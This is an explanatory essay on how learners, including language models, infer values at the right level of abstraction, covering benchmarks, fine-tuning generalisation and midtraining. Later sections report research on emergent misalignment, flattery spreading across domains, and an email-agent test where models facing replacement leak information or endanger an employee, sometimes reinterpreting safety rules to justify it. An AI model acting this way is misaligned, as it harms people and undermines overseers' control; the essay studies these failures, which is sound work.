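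1 + 0.06 × 20 + 0.04 × 5 = 2.4

Acting narrowly without asking results in a loss of only 2, so asking is no longer worthwhile unless the error rate is below 1 in 14, or about 7%.

*CAPTURE* (2026), a paper on AI agents that adapt to individual users, derives a rule for the case where both mistakes carry a penalty of 1. The agent should ask when its probability of being wrong is greater than the penalty for asking plus the error rate of the answer. The rule assumes that this error rate is the same whatever the true answer is. In practice it may differ, because a guest whose host has just served cheese may be more likely to say "yes" than "no".

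The three-question method can't detect wrong answers, because every possible sequence of answers leads to some level. A learner could instead always ask all four questions, about honey, cheese, the bath and the sick friend. Only five of the 16 possible sets of answers fit the ladder, so someone answering at random would give an inconsistent set about two-thirds of the time.

Inconsistent answers can also mean that the ladder is wrong. Someone who says "yes" to the bath and "no" to the cheese may have misunderstood a question, or may value chocolate as a comfort. Asking about soup and an old blanket would help the learner tell which explanation is right.

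Made-up answers are harder to detect, because a view invented on the spot may still be consistent. The learner could ask again a week later with different examples, or let the person choose freely between the chocolate and the concert. If the answers change with the wording or the day, the learner shouldn't take an expensive or permanent step based on one of them.

### Soares on noticing an ambiguity

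All these methods assume that the learner already knows which levels it is deciding between. Soares discusses the earlier step of noticing that the examples are ambiguous. Suppose programmers train a system on cases of happy people, rated highly, and cases of pointless suffering, rated poorly. They may never think to include machines that imitate happiness, because it seems too obvious that those don't count. A safe system would have to notice that its examples don't cover such machines and ask about them. Taylor and colleagues call the general problem inductive ambiguity identification.

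Asking is difficult because any set of examples leaves a huge number of questions open. Soares imagines a system that spends its first week asking about wind patterns and its second asking about differences in elevation. It can't tell from the examples alone that brains matter more than wind, so the programmers have long since lost interest by the time it asks whether the happy people need to have brains.

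Soares suggests studying how people learn concepts from a few examples, citing work by Tenenbaum and others. He also suggests using a model of the operators. A system that knew enough about people could predict that they care more about brains than about the breeze. The AI researcher Paul Christiano similarly says, in a comment on Arbital's article, that a moderately sophisticated system could predict how a person would respond to rival interpretations. On this view, the harder problem is getting the system to act on that knowledge.

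Recent assistants use such knowledge to some extent. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues have a language model propose what the user might want. A model that has learned from human writing is unlikely to start with the wind, but it can still miss a possibility that people rarely write about because they take it for granted, the kind of omission that worried Soares.

### Armstrong on extending values to new situations

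Stuart Armstrong, who wrote *Concept Extrapolation* with Franklin and others, has worked on what a system should do when a concept behind its goals splinters. In AXRP's *18 - Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), a podcast interview with Daniel Filan, he describes a system that learns from pictures of smiling people with the word "happy" written on them and unsmiling people with the word "sad". When it later sees unsmiling people with the word "happy", it should generate several candidates for its goal, such as one based on the faces and one based on the words.

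Armstrong points out that the number of candidates depends on what else the system has seen. In another example, every training picture has either two zeros, one above the other, or two ones. A person sees two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but each curve of each digit could also be a feature. If the system then sees unlabelled pictures with a zero above a one, it learns that the top and bottom digits can differ. It needs to distinguish the left and right halves of a digit only if it sees pictures in which they vary separately. Similarly, a learner can start by asking only about the kinds of pleasure it has come across, as long as it asks about any new kind before acting on it.

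#### Satisfying several candidates at once

Armstrong suggests that a system could combine the candidates conservatively instead of choosing one, for example by adding the logarithms of their scores. This ranks options in the same order as multiplying the scores, which gives zero to any option that scores zero on even one candidate.

Suppose the learner is planning 12 evenings, each with either chocolate or a concert, and a concert gives three times as much pleasure as chocolate (another invented figure). With c evenings of chocolate, the score is c if only chocolate counts and c + 3(12 − c) if all pleasure counts. The product of the two scores is highest with nine evenings of chocolate and three concerts, which score 9 and 18. Twelve concerts would score 36 if all pleasure counts but 0 if only chocolate does, so the product would be 0 and the learner would not choose them.

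The learner can use this method without asking a question, and a mixed plan gives it a chance to see how the person reacts to the concerts. But the product doesn't depend on how probable each level is unless the learner adds weights. Armstrong calls the method a placeholder and accepts that it doesn't really work for values that are directly opposed. A secretly drugged drink is such a case because it is a great good if any pleasure counts and a serious harm if only wanted pleasures count. A compromise would still drug the person some of the time, so the learner has to ask or leave the drug out.

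### Can the learner know the costs?

One objection is that the costs of 5 and 20 are themselves facts about what the person values, so a learner that knew them would already know much of what it is trying to find out. Filan puts a similar difficulty to Armstrong. Some changes in the world, such as one more block in the Bitcoin blockchain, make no difference to a value, while others, such as everyone losing consciousness, matter enormously. Armstrong agrees that people use human judgement to tell these apart.

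Each hypothesis implies how bad a mistake would be if that hypothesis were true. If the person values only chocolate, a weekend of concerts gives them nothing they care about, and the learner can work this out without knowing whether the hypothesis is true. But the hypotheses don't provide a common scale for comparing mistakes between them. Neither implies, for example, that a wasted weekend under one hypothesis is four times as bad as a missed concert under the other.

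The learner often doesn't need an exact scale, however. If there is a 40% chance that the broad level is right, asking is the best choice as long as the loss from the narrow mistake is more than 2.5 times the loss from asking, and the loss from the broad mistake is more than about 1.7 times the loss from asking. A learner that can't tell whether the losses from the two mistakes are 5 and 20 or 10 and 8 should ask in either case. Rough estimates of the losses are less helpful when the probabilities are close to a threshold.

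*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) offers another reply. People value many things as a means to others, so a system can infer their attitudes to outcomes it has never seen them face, including unprecedented catastrophes. Someone who values chocolate, music or friendship generally needs to be alive and reasonably healthy to enjoy them, so a drug that might kill them is very bad on all five levels. But this reasoning doesn't help with a drug that is safe and leaves the rest of the person's life unchanged. If the person objects to the pleasure it gives, they object to it for its own sake, and the system can't infer this from what the drug would prevent them from doing.

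The learner can also ask directly how much someone minds questions and wrong actions. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let users set the penalty for each. Someone who can't say how broadly they value pleasure may still know that they would much rather miss a concert than be given a drug without their consent. That answer only ranks the two mistakes, but it is enough to rule out the drug.

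## Testing which level a language model has inferred

Suppose a user tells a language model about three chocolates they enjoyed, and it suggests a fourth. The suggestion doesn't show which level the model has inferred, because another chocolate fits all five levels. A tester has to ask about things that fit some levels but not others.

### Asking about each level in turn

The tester describes something a person valued, such as a chocolate they chose freely, and asks the model how likely the person is to value each of several other things for the same reason. There is one for each level, from narrowest to broadest: another chocolate, honey, cheese, a massage, and sitting up all night with a sick friend. A parking fine, which no level includes, serves as a check. The model should give high likelihoods up to the level it has inferred and low ones beyond it.

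The tester repeats the questions after giving the model three chocolates as examples, to see whether its answers become narrower, and after giving it three varied examples, to see whether they become broader. The table shows invented results for one model.

| New case | Narrowest level that includes it | After one chocolate | After three chocolates | After a chocolate, a bath and a song |
|---|---|---|---|---|
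| Another chocolate | Chocolate's pleasure | 97% | 98% | 96% |
| Honey | Pleasures of sweet food | 60% | 22% | 94% |
| Cheese | Pleasures of taste | 45% | 10% | 92% |
| A massage | Pleasure as such | 15% | 5% | 90% |
| A night with a sick friend | All the goods in a life | 8% | 4% | 20% |
| A parking fine | None | 2% | 2% | 2% |

Only the three broadest levels include cheese, and only the two broadest include a massage. If the model averages over the levels, the gap between its answers for cheese and for a massage is the probability it gives to the pleasures of taste. After one chocolate, that gap is 30 points and the gap between another chocolate and honey is 37, so the model gives similar probabilities to the pleasures of taste and to chocolate's pleasure. After three chocolates, the gap between another chocolate and honey is 76 points, so the model gives most of the probability to chocolate's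 pleasure. After the varied examples, the largest drop comes after the massage, so the model gives the most probability to pleasure as such.

The table also shows how much the model learns from extra examples. After one chocolate, it favours chocolate's pleasure over the pleasures of sweet food by 37 to 15, or about 2.5 to 1. After three, the ratio is 76 to 12, or about 6.3 to 1. Dividing the second ratio by the first cancels out the prior, which affects both equally, and shows that the two extra chocolates multiplied the odds by about 2.6. With the sizes used on the ladder, the size principle would multiply them by 16. The model's generalisation narrows with more examples, but much less than it should if the examples are random draws.

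The tester can then change the story so that the person ate the three chocolates at a tasting that offered nothing else. A model that takes account of how the examples arose should give honey and cheese much higher probabilities than it did after three free choices. If its answers don't change, it is probably responding to the repetition of chocolate.

### Other reasons for a yes or a no

A model can accept a new case for reasons unrelated to the examples. It may tend to answer yes, which asking about the parking fine would reveal. It may also answer yes because most people like cheese, so the tester should ask whether the person likes cheese before giving any examples, then see how much the examples change the answer.

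The words of an example can affect a model's answer even when their meaning is irrelevant. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) describes an assistant with a stored note that the user enjoys a lively home and often organises small reunions. When the user asks for help with a moody cat, words from the note, such as "lively" and "reunion", become much more probable in the reply, although they have nothing to do with the cat. The paper attributes this to a general tendency to reuse words from the prompt, but it could be mistaken for a value inferred at too broad a level. A tester could check for this tendency with a prompt that mentions three chocolates the person never noticed.

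Each question needs its own prompt. People in Lewis and Frank's experiments seemed to carry examples over from one trial to the next, and a model can do the same if the prompt includes earlier questions and answers.

Asking the model for a probability is also better than asking for a yes or no many times and counting the answers. A model that assigns a 60% probability to the person valuing honey may answer yes ten times out of ten. *CogGym* reports that repeated answers from one model vary much less than answers from different people. The variation was 72% of the human level for GPT-5.2, 38% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 10% for Claude Opus.

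#### Invented words

Models may recognise a well-known experiment and repeat its published result. When *CogGym* asked models to name the studies behind 175 experiments, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the exact title for 17% of them. Whether a model recognised a study was not significantly related to how closely its answers matched people's, but researchers can avoid the risk by using invented materials.

Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Taxonomies*, arranged eight made-up entities, with names such as "ruper", in a tree of categories and gave the members of each category made-up properties in common. They added sentences stating these properties to the training text of several small research models. They also taught the models a new property of one entity and measured the probability they then assigned to that property for the entity's closest relative. For that relative, the models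 assigned the new property a higher probability than properties they had learned for entities in other categories. This difference disappeared without the shared properties.

This method measures how far a model generalises a fact without asking it directly. But replacing chocolate and cheese with invented words would remove the knowledge that people use to judge what someone else values. The test would then show whether a model can use a hierarchy, not which level it infers when someone likes chocolate. Sobotka and colleagues also found that when a prompt implied a different grouping, the models followed the prompt. A test question can likewise suggest a hierarchy that the model wouldn't otherwise have used.

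### Do models become narrower after several examples?

Padmanabhan and colleagues tested this by giving models the same kind of number-game questions that people had answered. They added a version with 500 well-known cities and 18 categories, such as capitals and cities in Europe. Frankfurt and Marseille are both in Europe and in the northern hemisphere. The list has 116 European cities and 449 northern-hemisphere ones, so by the size principle the pair is (449/116)², or about 15, times as likely if the category is Europe than if it is the northern hemisphere.

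They tested five models, all from 2024 or earlier, with three prompts. The plain prompt gave only the examples and the question. The second included worked examples, such as one that accepted 24 because all the numbers so far were divisible by 3. The third listed the relevant properties of every number or city in the question, for instance that 64 is even, a perfect square and a power of 2.

With the plain prompt, the models mostly didn't move towards the smallest fitting category as the number of examples increased. GPT-4o improved slightly with three and four examples. The table shows how often each model answered yes in the number game. People answered yes to 24% of the same questions.

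| Model | Plain prompt | Worked examples | Properties listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 85% | 59% | 23% |
| Mistral-7B | 52% | 78% | 79% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 42% | 12% | 68% |
| GPT-4o | 34% | 11% | 25% |
| GPT-3.5 | 4% | 38% | 7% |

Padmanabhan and colleagues write that the models said yes most of the time with the plain prompt, but in the number game only Llama and Mistral did. GPT-3.5 said yes too rarely. Matching people's overall rate of yes answers isn't enough either. When the properties were listed, Llama said yes about as often as people did, but it still narrowed its generalisations less with numbers than with cities.

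#### How the score treats extreme answers

Padmanabhan and colleagues compared each model's answers with every category that fitted the examples, using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the model accepts most members of a category and few other things. Suppose the example is 16, and the categories are the 7 powers of two and the 50 even numbers. A model that says yes to all 100 numbers without considering any category scores 0.13 for powers of two and 0.67 for even numbers, so it appears to prefer the broad category. A model that accepts only 16, also without considering any category, scores 0.25 and 0.04, so it appears to prefer the narrow one.

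For this reason it matters that Padmanabhan and colleagues report both which category matched best and how well the smallest one matched. When they listed the properties, GPT-3.5 strongly favoured the smallest category on the first measure but improved much less on the second. In the number game, GPT-4o did as well as people on both measures.

#### What listing the properties adds

When Padmanabhan and colleagues asked GPT-4o directly whether numbers were prime, divisible by 7 and so on, its average F1 score was 0.98, so it could already recognise these properties. It seems to have failed with the plain prompt because it didn't use them to form hypotheses. Listing the properties supplied the hypotheses, much as Xu and Tenenbaum's tree of clusters did for their Bayesian model.

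The list is also a strong hint, because it contains only the 33 kinds of property that the researchers were looking for and no ranges such as "between 10 and 20", which people often consider. The result shows that GPT-4o could choose well among the categories it was given, but not that it would have thought of the right ones.

For values, a tester could ask the chocolate questions twice, the second time adding that chocolate is sweet, something people taste, and pleasant. If the model generalised more narrowly only with this addition, it could use these levels of abstraction when given them but wouldn't generate them unprompted. Few users would list them when mentioning a chocolate they liked.

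Worked examples can have a similar effect. In *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* (2025), models read eight worked examples before forming hypotheses about a new tree of categories. The examples helped when their trees had the same number of levels as the new one, particularly with three or four levels, but examples with single-level trees made no significant difference. A tester who wants to know a model's default should therefore leave worked examples out.

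### A model that stays with its one example

Bazigaran and Sohn gave the same sets of numbers to o1-mini, a 2024 OpenAI model that reasons before it answers. They asked about every number from 1 to 100 and repeated each question ten times. After seeing a single number, such as 10 or 43, the model accepted almost no others, while people also accepted some nearby numbers and some that followed a rule, such as multiples of 5. With more examples, o1-mini began to find rules, and with four, its answers matched the Bayesian model's about as closely as people's answers did.

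Bazigaran and Sohn measured how far o1-mini and people were from several versions of the Bayesian model. Over all the sets, o1-mini's distance from the full model was 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.36 for people. The version closest to o1-mini, at 0.42, ignored the priors and used only the hypothesis with the highest likelihood. This version fitted people worst, at 0.66. Removing the size principle increased the distance for o1-mini to 0.65 but slightly reduced it for people.

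A learner that ignores priors doesn't generalise beyond its examples, because the size principle alone favours the set that contains only those examples. After a single 10, it favours "just 10" over "multiples of 5" by 20 to 1. Such a learner would see someone enjoy a truffle and conclude that they value only that particular truffle.

The yes-or-no format could explain part of the result, though. After seeing one number, a careful learner might give nearly every other number a probability below one half. It would then answer no to almost all of them, even though it was considering several rules. A group of people would still produce a gradual pattern, because some would say yes and others no. Ten runs of one model vary much less, so the same uncertainty might not show in the answers. Asking o1-mini for probabilities would show whether it had ignored the broader rules.

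Bazigaran and Sohn also tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3-8B, which produced less systematic patterns. On the same sets of numbers, one model accepted nearly everything and another almost nothing, so these experiments don't support a general claim that language models infer values too narrowly or too broadly.

### Newer models

*CogGym* tested 50 models, released up to April 2026, on 258 experiments on everyday reasoning, which cover far more than how people generalise. On the experiments presented as text, the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, accounted for 59% of the variation in people's average answers. By the same measure, one half of the participants accounted for 93% of the variation in the other half's answers.

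Few people who saw the number-game set 15, 39, 35, discussed earlier, thought 41 was likely to come next. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 all answered that it was in every run, because 41 is odd. The models generalised to odd numbers rather than to the smaller group in the teens and thirties. *CogGym* selected this case because the mismatch between people's and models' answers was severe, so the case doesn't show how often newer models make this choice.

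Bazigaran and Sohn estimated that people gave mathematical rules, rather than ranges, a prior weight of 0.9, and that o1-mini gave them a weight of 1, the maximum. A model that favours rules this strongly might also favour levels with a short, familiar name, like "pleasure", over levels that need a longer description. Nobody has shown this for values, but a tester could check by including a level without a name, such as the pleasures of foods that melt in the mouth.

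*Towards Natural Personalization* (2026) tests something closer to everyday use. Models followed a user's preference less well in new scenarios than in the kind of situation where the user had expressed it. They may have inferred too narrow a level. However, several of the models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro, did better in the new scenarios with a reminder than in the original ones without it. These models may have inferred a suitable level but failed to recall the preference.

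### The Deep Value Benchmark

A patient always chooses doctors who take time to explain the treatment options, and by coincidence all these doctors practise family medicine. An assistant could conclude that the patient values making informed decisions or prefers family doctors. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to introduce a test of whether models infer a value or a surface feature that happens to accompany it.

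The experiment used 11 values from Ross's duties and Schwartz's inventory, and 20 pairs of opposite surface features, such as formal and informal ways of addressing the user. A model first read 5, 20 or 40 choices a user had made between two AI tools. For example, the user might always choose a tool that avoids harm and uses formal language over one that promotes justice and uses informal language. The model then predicted which tool the user would choose when the surface features were swapped, so that the tool that avoids harm used informal language and the one that promotes justice used formal language.

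Nine models gave about 105,000 answers, and 30% of their choices followed the value. That share ranged from 23% for GPT-4.1 mini to 40% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, so every model followed the surface feature more often than the value. Larger models did no better overall than smaller ones from the same family. All nine models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the results may not apply to current assistants.

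The models followed the value 31% of the time after 5 choices and 30% after 20 or 40, so more examples didn't help. Asking them to reason step by step lowered the score to 25%, apparently because their reasoning often mentioned the surface features. Reasoning had helped GPT-4o in the number game, but there the worked examples pointed it towards the right kind of property. When Ashkinaze and colleagues explicitly told the models to follow the deeper value, the score rose only to 33%.

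#### Why more examples didn't help

In the choices that the models read, the value and the feature always occur together. A user who cares only about avoiding harm would choose the first tool every time, and so would a user who cares only about formal language. Both hypotheses have the same likelihood after 5 choices or 40, so the posterior odds equal the prior odds. A perfect Bayesian learner's score would also stay flat as the number of choices increased, and would depend entirely on its priors.

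The calculation changes if people follow some preferences more consistently than others. Suppose, for illustration, that they act on a preference for formal language 95% of the time but on a moral value only 80% of the time. Five choices out of five then favour the preference for formal language over the moral value by about 2.4 to 1, and 40 out of 40 favour it by nearly 1,000 to 1. A learner that assumed this would follow the value less often as the choices accumulated. The models' scores barely changed, so there is no sign that they reasoned this way.

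*Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) compares examples that several rules could explain with examples that point to one rule. Models were more accurate with the second kind, and the advantage generally grew as the number of examples rose from two to eight. The benchmark could include such examples by having the user sometimes choose an option that fits the value but has the other feature. Suppose a model starts with odds of 3 to 7 in favour of the value, and the user follows whatever they care about nine times in ten. One choice that separates the value from the feature would multiply the odds by 9, giving the value a probability of 27/34, or about 79%. If the model's score hardly changed after several such choices, that would be evidence that the model had failed to learn, rather than that it had started with an unhelpful prior.

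#### Whether following the feature is a mistake

Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that it isn't always reasonable to expect a model to predict the choice that follows the value. People do sometimes choose software because they like how it addresses them. The benchmark has no human score on the main task, so it doesn't show what people would infer from the same choices. In one check, people were told which value the user preferred and predicted the matching option 91% of the time. In another, they were told which value and feature each option had and matched them correctly 98% of the time. These checks show that the descriptions are clear to someone who knows what to look for, but the models had to infer the value.

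The values can also overlap. In one item, a user chooses between two tools for reviewing contracts. One adapts to the user and tries to limit harm to the people involved. The other behaves the same way every time and corrects its past errors. Correcting errors in a contract also prevents harm, so someone who cares about avoiding harm might choose either tool. The tools differ much more clearly in whether they adapt to the user.

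The models may have failed to identify the value. They were highly accurate when Ashkinaze and colleagues gave them the checks designed for people, which state the values. The instruction to follow the deeper value may have helped so little because it didn't name that value. A tester could check this by listing the values and features of every option, as Padmanabhan and colleagues listed the properties of numbers. If the score rose well above 33%, the main problem would be that the models hadn't thought of the value. If it stayed low, the models would be considering the value and still judging the feature more likely.

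A low score matters even if no answer can be shown to be wrong. People who delegate choices to an assistant will rarely give it examples that distinguish every value from the features that happen to coincide with it, so the assistant will rely on its priors in many cases. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that differences between models, or changes over time, may be more useful than the raw scores.

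#### A surface feature is not a narrower level

The benchmark tests whether a model follows a value, such as harm avoidance, or another feature of the examples, such as formal language. These aren't narrower and broader versions of the same thing, the way chocolate, taste and pleasure are. A model could therefore follow the value every time and still infer it at the wrong level of abstraction, especially since each test question comes from the same area of life as its examples, such as law or healthcare.

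A tester could adapt the materials to measure which level a model has inferred. Suppose a user repeatedly chooses legal tools that don't harm the user's own clients. The underlying value could cover only clients, everyone involved in a case, people in general, or any creature that can suffer. The tester would make both options equally formal and ask about a tool that might harm a witness, then a stranger, then an animal. If the model predicts that the user would protect the witness but not the stranger, it has inferred a value that covers only people involved in the case, even if it would score 100% on the original benchmark.

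## Training a model to learn the intended level

When a language model infers a value from examples in a prompt, the inference lasts only for that conversation. To make the model act on a value in every conversation, developers usually fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Each example pairs a prompt with a good response, and the training makes those responses more probable.

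Training examples also don't determine the level of abstraction by themselves. Suppose a developer fine-tunes an assistant on conversations in which it picks chocolate as a treat for someone. The assistant would give the same responses, and do equally well in training, whether it valued the pleasure of chocolate, the pleasures of taste or pleasure in general. Something other than the examples must determine how it responds when a user asks about a spa.

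### The default in training

A small linear model shows where a default can come from. Suppose each treat has five features, each 1 or 0: whether it involves chocolate, is sweet, is something people taste, is pleasant, and is one of the goods in a life. The model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results to get a score. The trainer wants every chocolate to score 1. Chocolates have all five features, so any weights that add up to 1 will work. All the weight could go on "chocolate", which gives the narrowest level, or on "pleasant", which gives pleasure as such.

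Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes the weights in small steps that reduce the error. If the weights start at 0, they all grow together and stop at 0.2 each. Honey then scores 0.8, cheese 0.6, a warm bath 0.4 and a night with a sick friend 0.2. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) calls a tendency like this an implicit inductive bias, because nobody designed the training method to have it. In linear models, the bias is towards solutions whose weights are small overall. Like a prior, it ranks the possible solutions without ruling any out.

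A thousand more chocolates won't change the model's weights, because the error is already 0, whereas the size principle would have made a Bayesian learner almost certain of the narrowest level after three. The model's default depends on how it represents treats. If it records pleasantness as 2 instead of 1, the bath's score rises from 0.4 to about 0.63 with the same examples. Language models aren't linear and they learn their own features, so a developer has to find their defaults by experiment instead of calculating them this way.

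### Why a broad trait can be easier to learn

Much of the evidence about this default comes from a failure called emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) describes how Betley and colleagues discovered it by fine-tuning GPT-4o only on insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. For example, it suggested violence as a way to make money quickly. Turner and colleagues later got similar results with bad advice about medicine, finance and extreme sports. In the medical examples, the narrow trait is giving bad medical advice, and the broad trait is being harmful in general.

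Soligo, Turner and colleagues investigated why models learn the broad trait. According to *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026), they found that the general solution is much easier to reach than the narrow one, based on measures of efficiency and stability. Zhang and colleagues then looked for a narrower solution by fine-tuning one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, on risky financial advice several times, varying how the size of the training steps rose and fell. No run learned the advice equally well and behaved much better on other questions. A narrower solution may still exist, since they varied only the step-size schedule.

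#### Why the size principle doesn't prevent this

The size principle seems to predict that the model would learn the narrow trait instead. Suppose one question in ten is medical. If the examples were random draws from everything the model should answer badly, each medical example would favour the narrow trait over the broad one by 10 to 1, and the thousands of examples in a typical dataset would outweigh almost any prior.

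Fine-tuning often doesn't treat the choice of questions as evidence. Zhang et al. and Domingues et al. both trained their models to predict only the responses, not the prompts. A model that gives bad advice about everything predicts bad medical responses just as well as one that gives bad advice only about medicine. The two traits therefore have equal likelihoods, as they would under weak sampling. More medical examples don't distinguish them, so the model learns whichever trait training favours by default.

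#### How far a trait spreads

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, measured how a trait spreads from one domain to another. They fine-tuned five models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on unsafe advice or on flattery, and compared how often each trait appeared inside and outside the trained domain. The two rates followed a simple relationship:

Φ⁻¹(rate outside) ≈ α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate inside)

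Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The slope β measures how quickly the trait spreads as the model learns it. With invented values of −0.5 for α and 0.8 for β, a model that gives unsafe answers to 50% of medical questions would give them to about 31% of questions about home repairs. If the medical rate rose to 84%, the home-repair rate would rise to about 62%.

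For each pair of domains, the five models fell roughly on one line. Common ways of restraining training, such as penalising large weights, changed the slope very little, so they reduced the spread mainly by making the model learn the trained behaviour less well. Training only the last few layers lowered the slope for unsafe advice. In the example, a slope of 0.4 would give a home-repair rate of 46% instead of 62% when the medical rate is 84%. But flattery spread almost completely to the other domains whichever layers Mukherjee and colleagues trained, so a developer can't rely on this method to keep every trait narrow.

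#### Disagreement about the cause

Domingues and colleagues write that the reason for such broad generalisation "remains contested". Some researchers think that fine-tuning strengthens a harmful persona the model already has. Others think that the examples imply a harmful intent, and others, including Soligo and colleagues, emphasise the training process. These explanations can overlap. For example, training may strengthen an existing persona more easily than it teaches a new rule about medicine.

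The effect may also be less stable than it looks. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to remove the misalignment almost immediately, but response length explained most of this. When the lengths matched, models could become misaligned and recover repeatedly. Zhang and colleagues found some broad misalignment even after training on the highest-voted human answers to chemistry questions, so part of the change may come from fine-tuning overwriting a model's earlier safety training.

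"Harmful in general" can also describe more than one level. Domingues and colleagues took eight models fine-tuned on 13 datasets and tested them for eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery and discrimination. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could differ greatly in which kinds they showed. A developer who looks only at the overall rate may know that a trait has spread without knowing what the model has learned.

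### Explaining the examples before fine-tuning

If the examples can't determine the level, a developer could try changing the model's default. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) propose doing this in a stage between pretraining, when a model learns from a large body of text, and fine-tuning. In this stage, which they call model spec midtraining, the model reads many synthetic documents about its intended behaviour and the reasons for it. (A model spec is a developer's document setting out how a model should behave.) Fine-tuning then trains the model on examples of the behaviour.

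#### The cheese experiment

Li and colleagues tested this with preferences about cheese, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. Someone with these preferences might value affordable things, or things associated with American culture, or might just like those cheeses. Liking those cheeses is a narrow value, and the other two are broader values that generalise it in different ways.

*Model Spec Midtraining* describes an experiment in which two copies of Llama 3.1-8B, a small open model, were trained on different documents. One set explained the cheese preferences by affordability and the other by American culture. The published data, which have the same title as the paper, include a made-up survey of Llama's food preferences and a review of a Californian Monterey Jack in Llama's voice. Both copies then received identical fine-tuning on the cheese preferences.

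The copies generalised differently. The first preferred more affordable items in areas such as art, transport and fashion, while the second endorsed more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Both copies had the same fine-tuning, so it can't explain the difference.

Li and colleagues also tested whether the documents alone were enough, since training on many documents about the merits of American culture may make a model more pro-American even without the cheese preferences. They trained models on the documents and then gave them general instruction training that left out the cheese preferences. These models showed the intended values in new areas less often than models trained on both the documents and the preferences, which suggests that the examples and the explanation worked together.

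#### Repeating it on six models

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the experiment as closely as the published materials allowed, using six models. To separate the two influences, they calculated

(documents and cheese − cheese only) − (documents only − neither)

where each term is how often a model showed the value. Suppose the documents raise pro-American answers by 10 percentage points without the cheese training and by 26 points with it. The result is then 16 points, the extra effect of the documents when the model also sees the examples they explain.

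For Llama, the result was 16 points for American culture but −4 points for affordability, which was not clearly different from zero. Across six models and two values, six of the 12 results were clearly positive, one was marginal and five were indistinguishable from zero. Three of the models that had read the American documents gave more pro-American answers without the cheese training than with it.

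Baines and colleagues had to reconstruct some of the data and scoring, and they trained each version only once, whereas Li and colleagues trained theirs four times. The repeat doesn't refute the original result, but it suggests that a model's existing default affects whether an explanation changes what it learns from examples.

#### Explaining a rule or adding subrules

Li and colleagues also tested midtraining on a more serious problem. A model acting as a company's email agent discovers that the company may replace it, and can prevent this by leaking information or endangering an employee. The fine-tuning examples were ordinary single-turn conversations, so the model had to apply what it learned to a very different situation.

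| Training | Harmful behaviour, Qwen2.5-32B | Harmful behaviour, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 68% | 54% |
| Examples with reasoning, no midtraining | 48% | 14% |
| Midtraining, then examples | 5% | 7% |

When Li and colleagues used enough examples, the advantage over examples with reasoning disappeared on Qwen3-32B because both methods brought the rate close to zero. Harder tests might show a difference between them again.

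Li and colleagues wrote three specs of the intended behaviour, all with the same five rules. The first contained only the rules, the second also explained the values behind them, and the third divided the rules into many subrules and was about as long as the second. Adding either the explanations or the subrules made harmful behaviour less common.

The models sometimes misused a rule in their reasoning, for example by reinterpreting a safety policy to justify a harmful action. With the bare rules, this happened 20% of the time in Qwen2.5-32B and 6% in Qwen3-32B. Subrules reduced these rates to 12% and 2%, and explanations reduced them to 2% and 0%. A subrule covers more cases, but the model still has to guess which other cases it applies to. An explanation gives the model a reason it can apply to cases that no subrule mentions.

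### Stress tests of midtraining

Baines and colleagues questioned how much of this would hold in realistic training. Their main experiments used an invented world in which a model assigns crews to trading voyages. The model can follow a charter, which sets rules about which crew is qualified and whose turn it is, or it can maximise profit by picking the cheapest crew. Some models were given documents about dispatchers who follow the charter, and others were given documents about dispatchers who maximise profit.

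#### A few conflicting examples

The fine-tuning examples were ambiguous because the charter and profit always favoured the same crew. Baines and colleagues then tested the models on cases where the two differed. GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, followed the charter 90% of the time if it had read documents about the charter, and maximised profit 92% of the time if it had read documents about profit. So the documents determined what it learned from the ambiguous examples.

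Next, they replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples (2%) with cases in which the dispatcher chose the rival motive. The charter model then followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the profit model maximised profit only 46% of the time.

A good Bayesian learner would also have switched from the charter to profit, though Baines and colleagues treat the switch as a sign that midtraining is fragile. The 8,028 ambiguous examples fit both motives equally well, so they are no evidence for either. All 164 informative examples contradict the charter and fit profit. Even if the learner assumes that one response in ten is a mistake, each of these examples favours profit by 9 to 1. The learner could reasonably keep following the charter only if it allowed for the possibility that a single cause, such as a bad batch of data, explained all 164.

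The result is still a warning for developers, whose datasets contain errors. If most of the examples are ambiguous, a few errors that favour the same rival can determine the outcome. Balanced errors can also do harm. When 10% of the examples favoured the charter, 10% favoured profit and the rest were ambiguous, both trained motives became weaker.

Midtraining held up better when Baines and colleagues repeated Li and colleagues' email-agent experiment with some of the good responses reversed. With 2% reversed, harmful behaviour in the midtrained Qwen2.5-32B rose from 6% to 31%, compared with 65% in a model without midtraining. With 20% reversed, it reached 67%, about the same as before any of this training. Midtraining may have held up better here because the remaining examples showed the intended behaviour instead of fitting both motives.

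#### Rules without demonstrations

A spec is most useful if it also covers behaviour that no example shows. Baines and colleagues fine-tuned models on clear demonstrations of five of the charter's seven clauses and tested them on the other two, which appeared only in the documents. GLM-4.5-Air followed these two clauses 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model that had never read the charter. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 37% and 26%. The gains shrank when the documents described the two clauses without worked cases.

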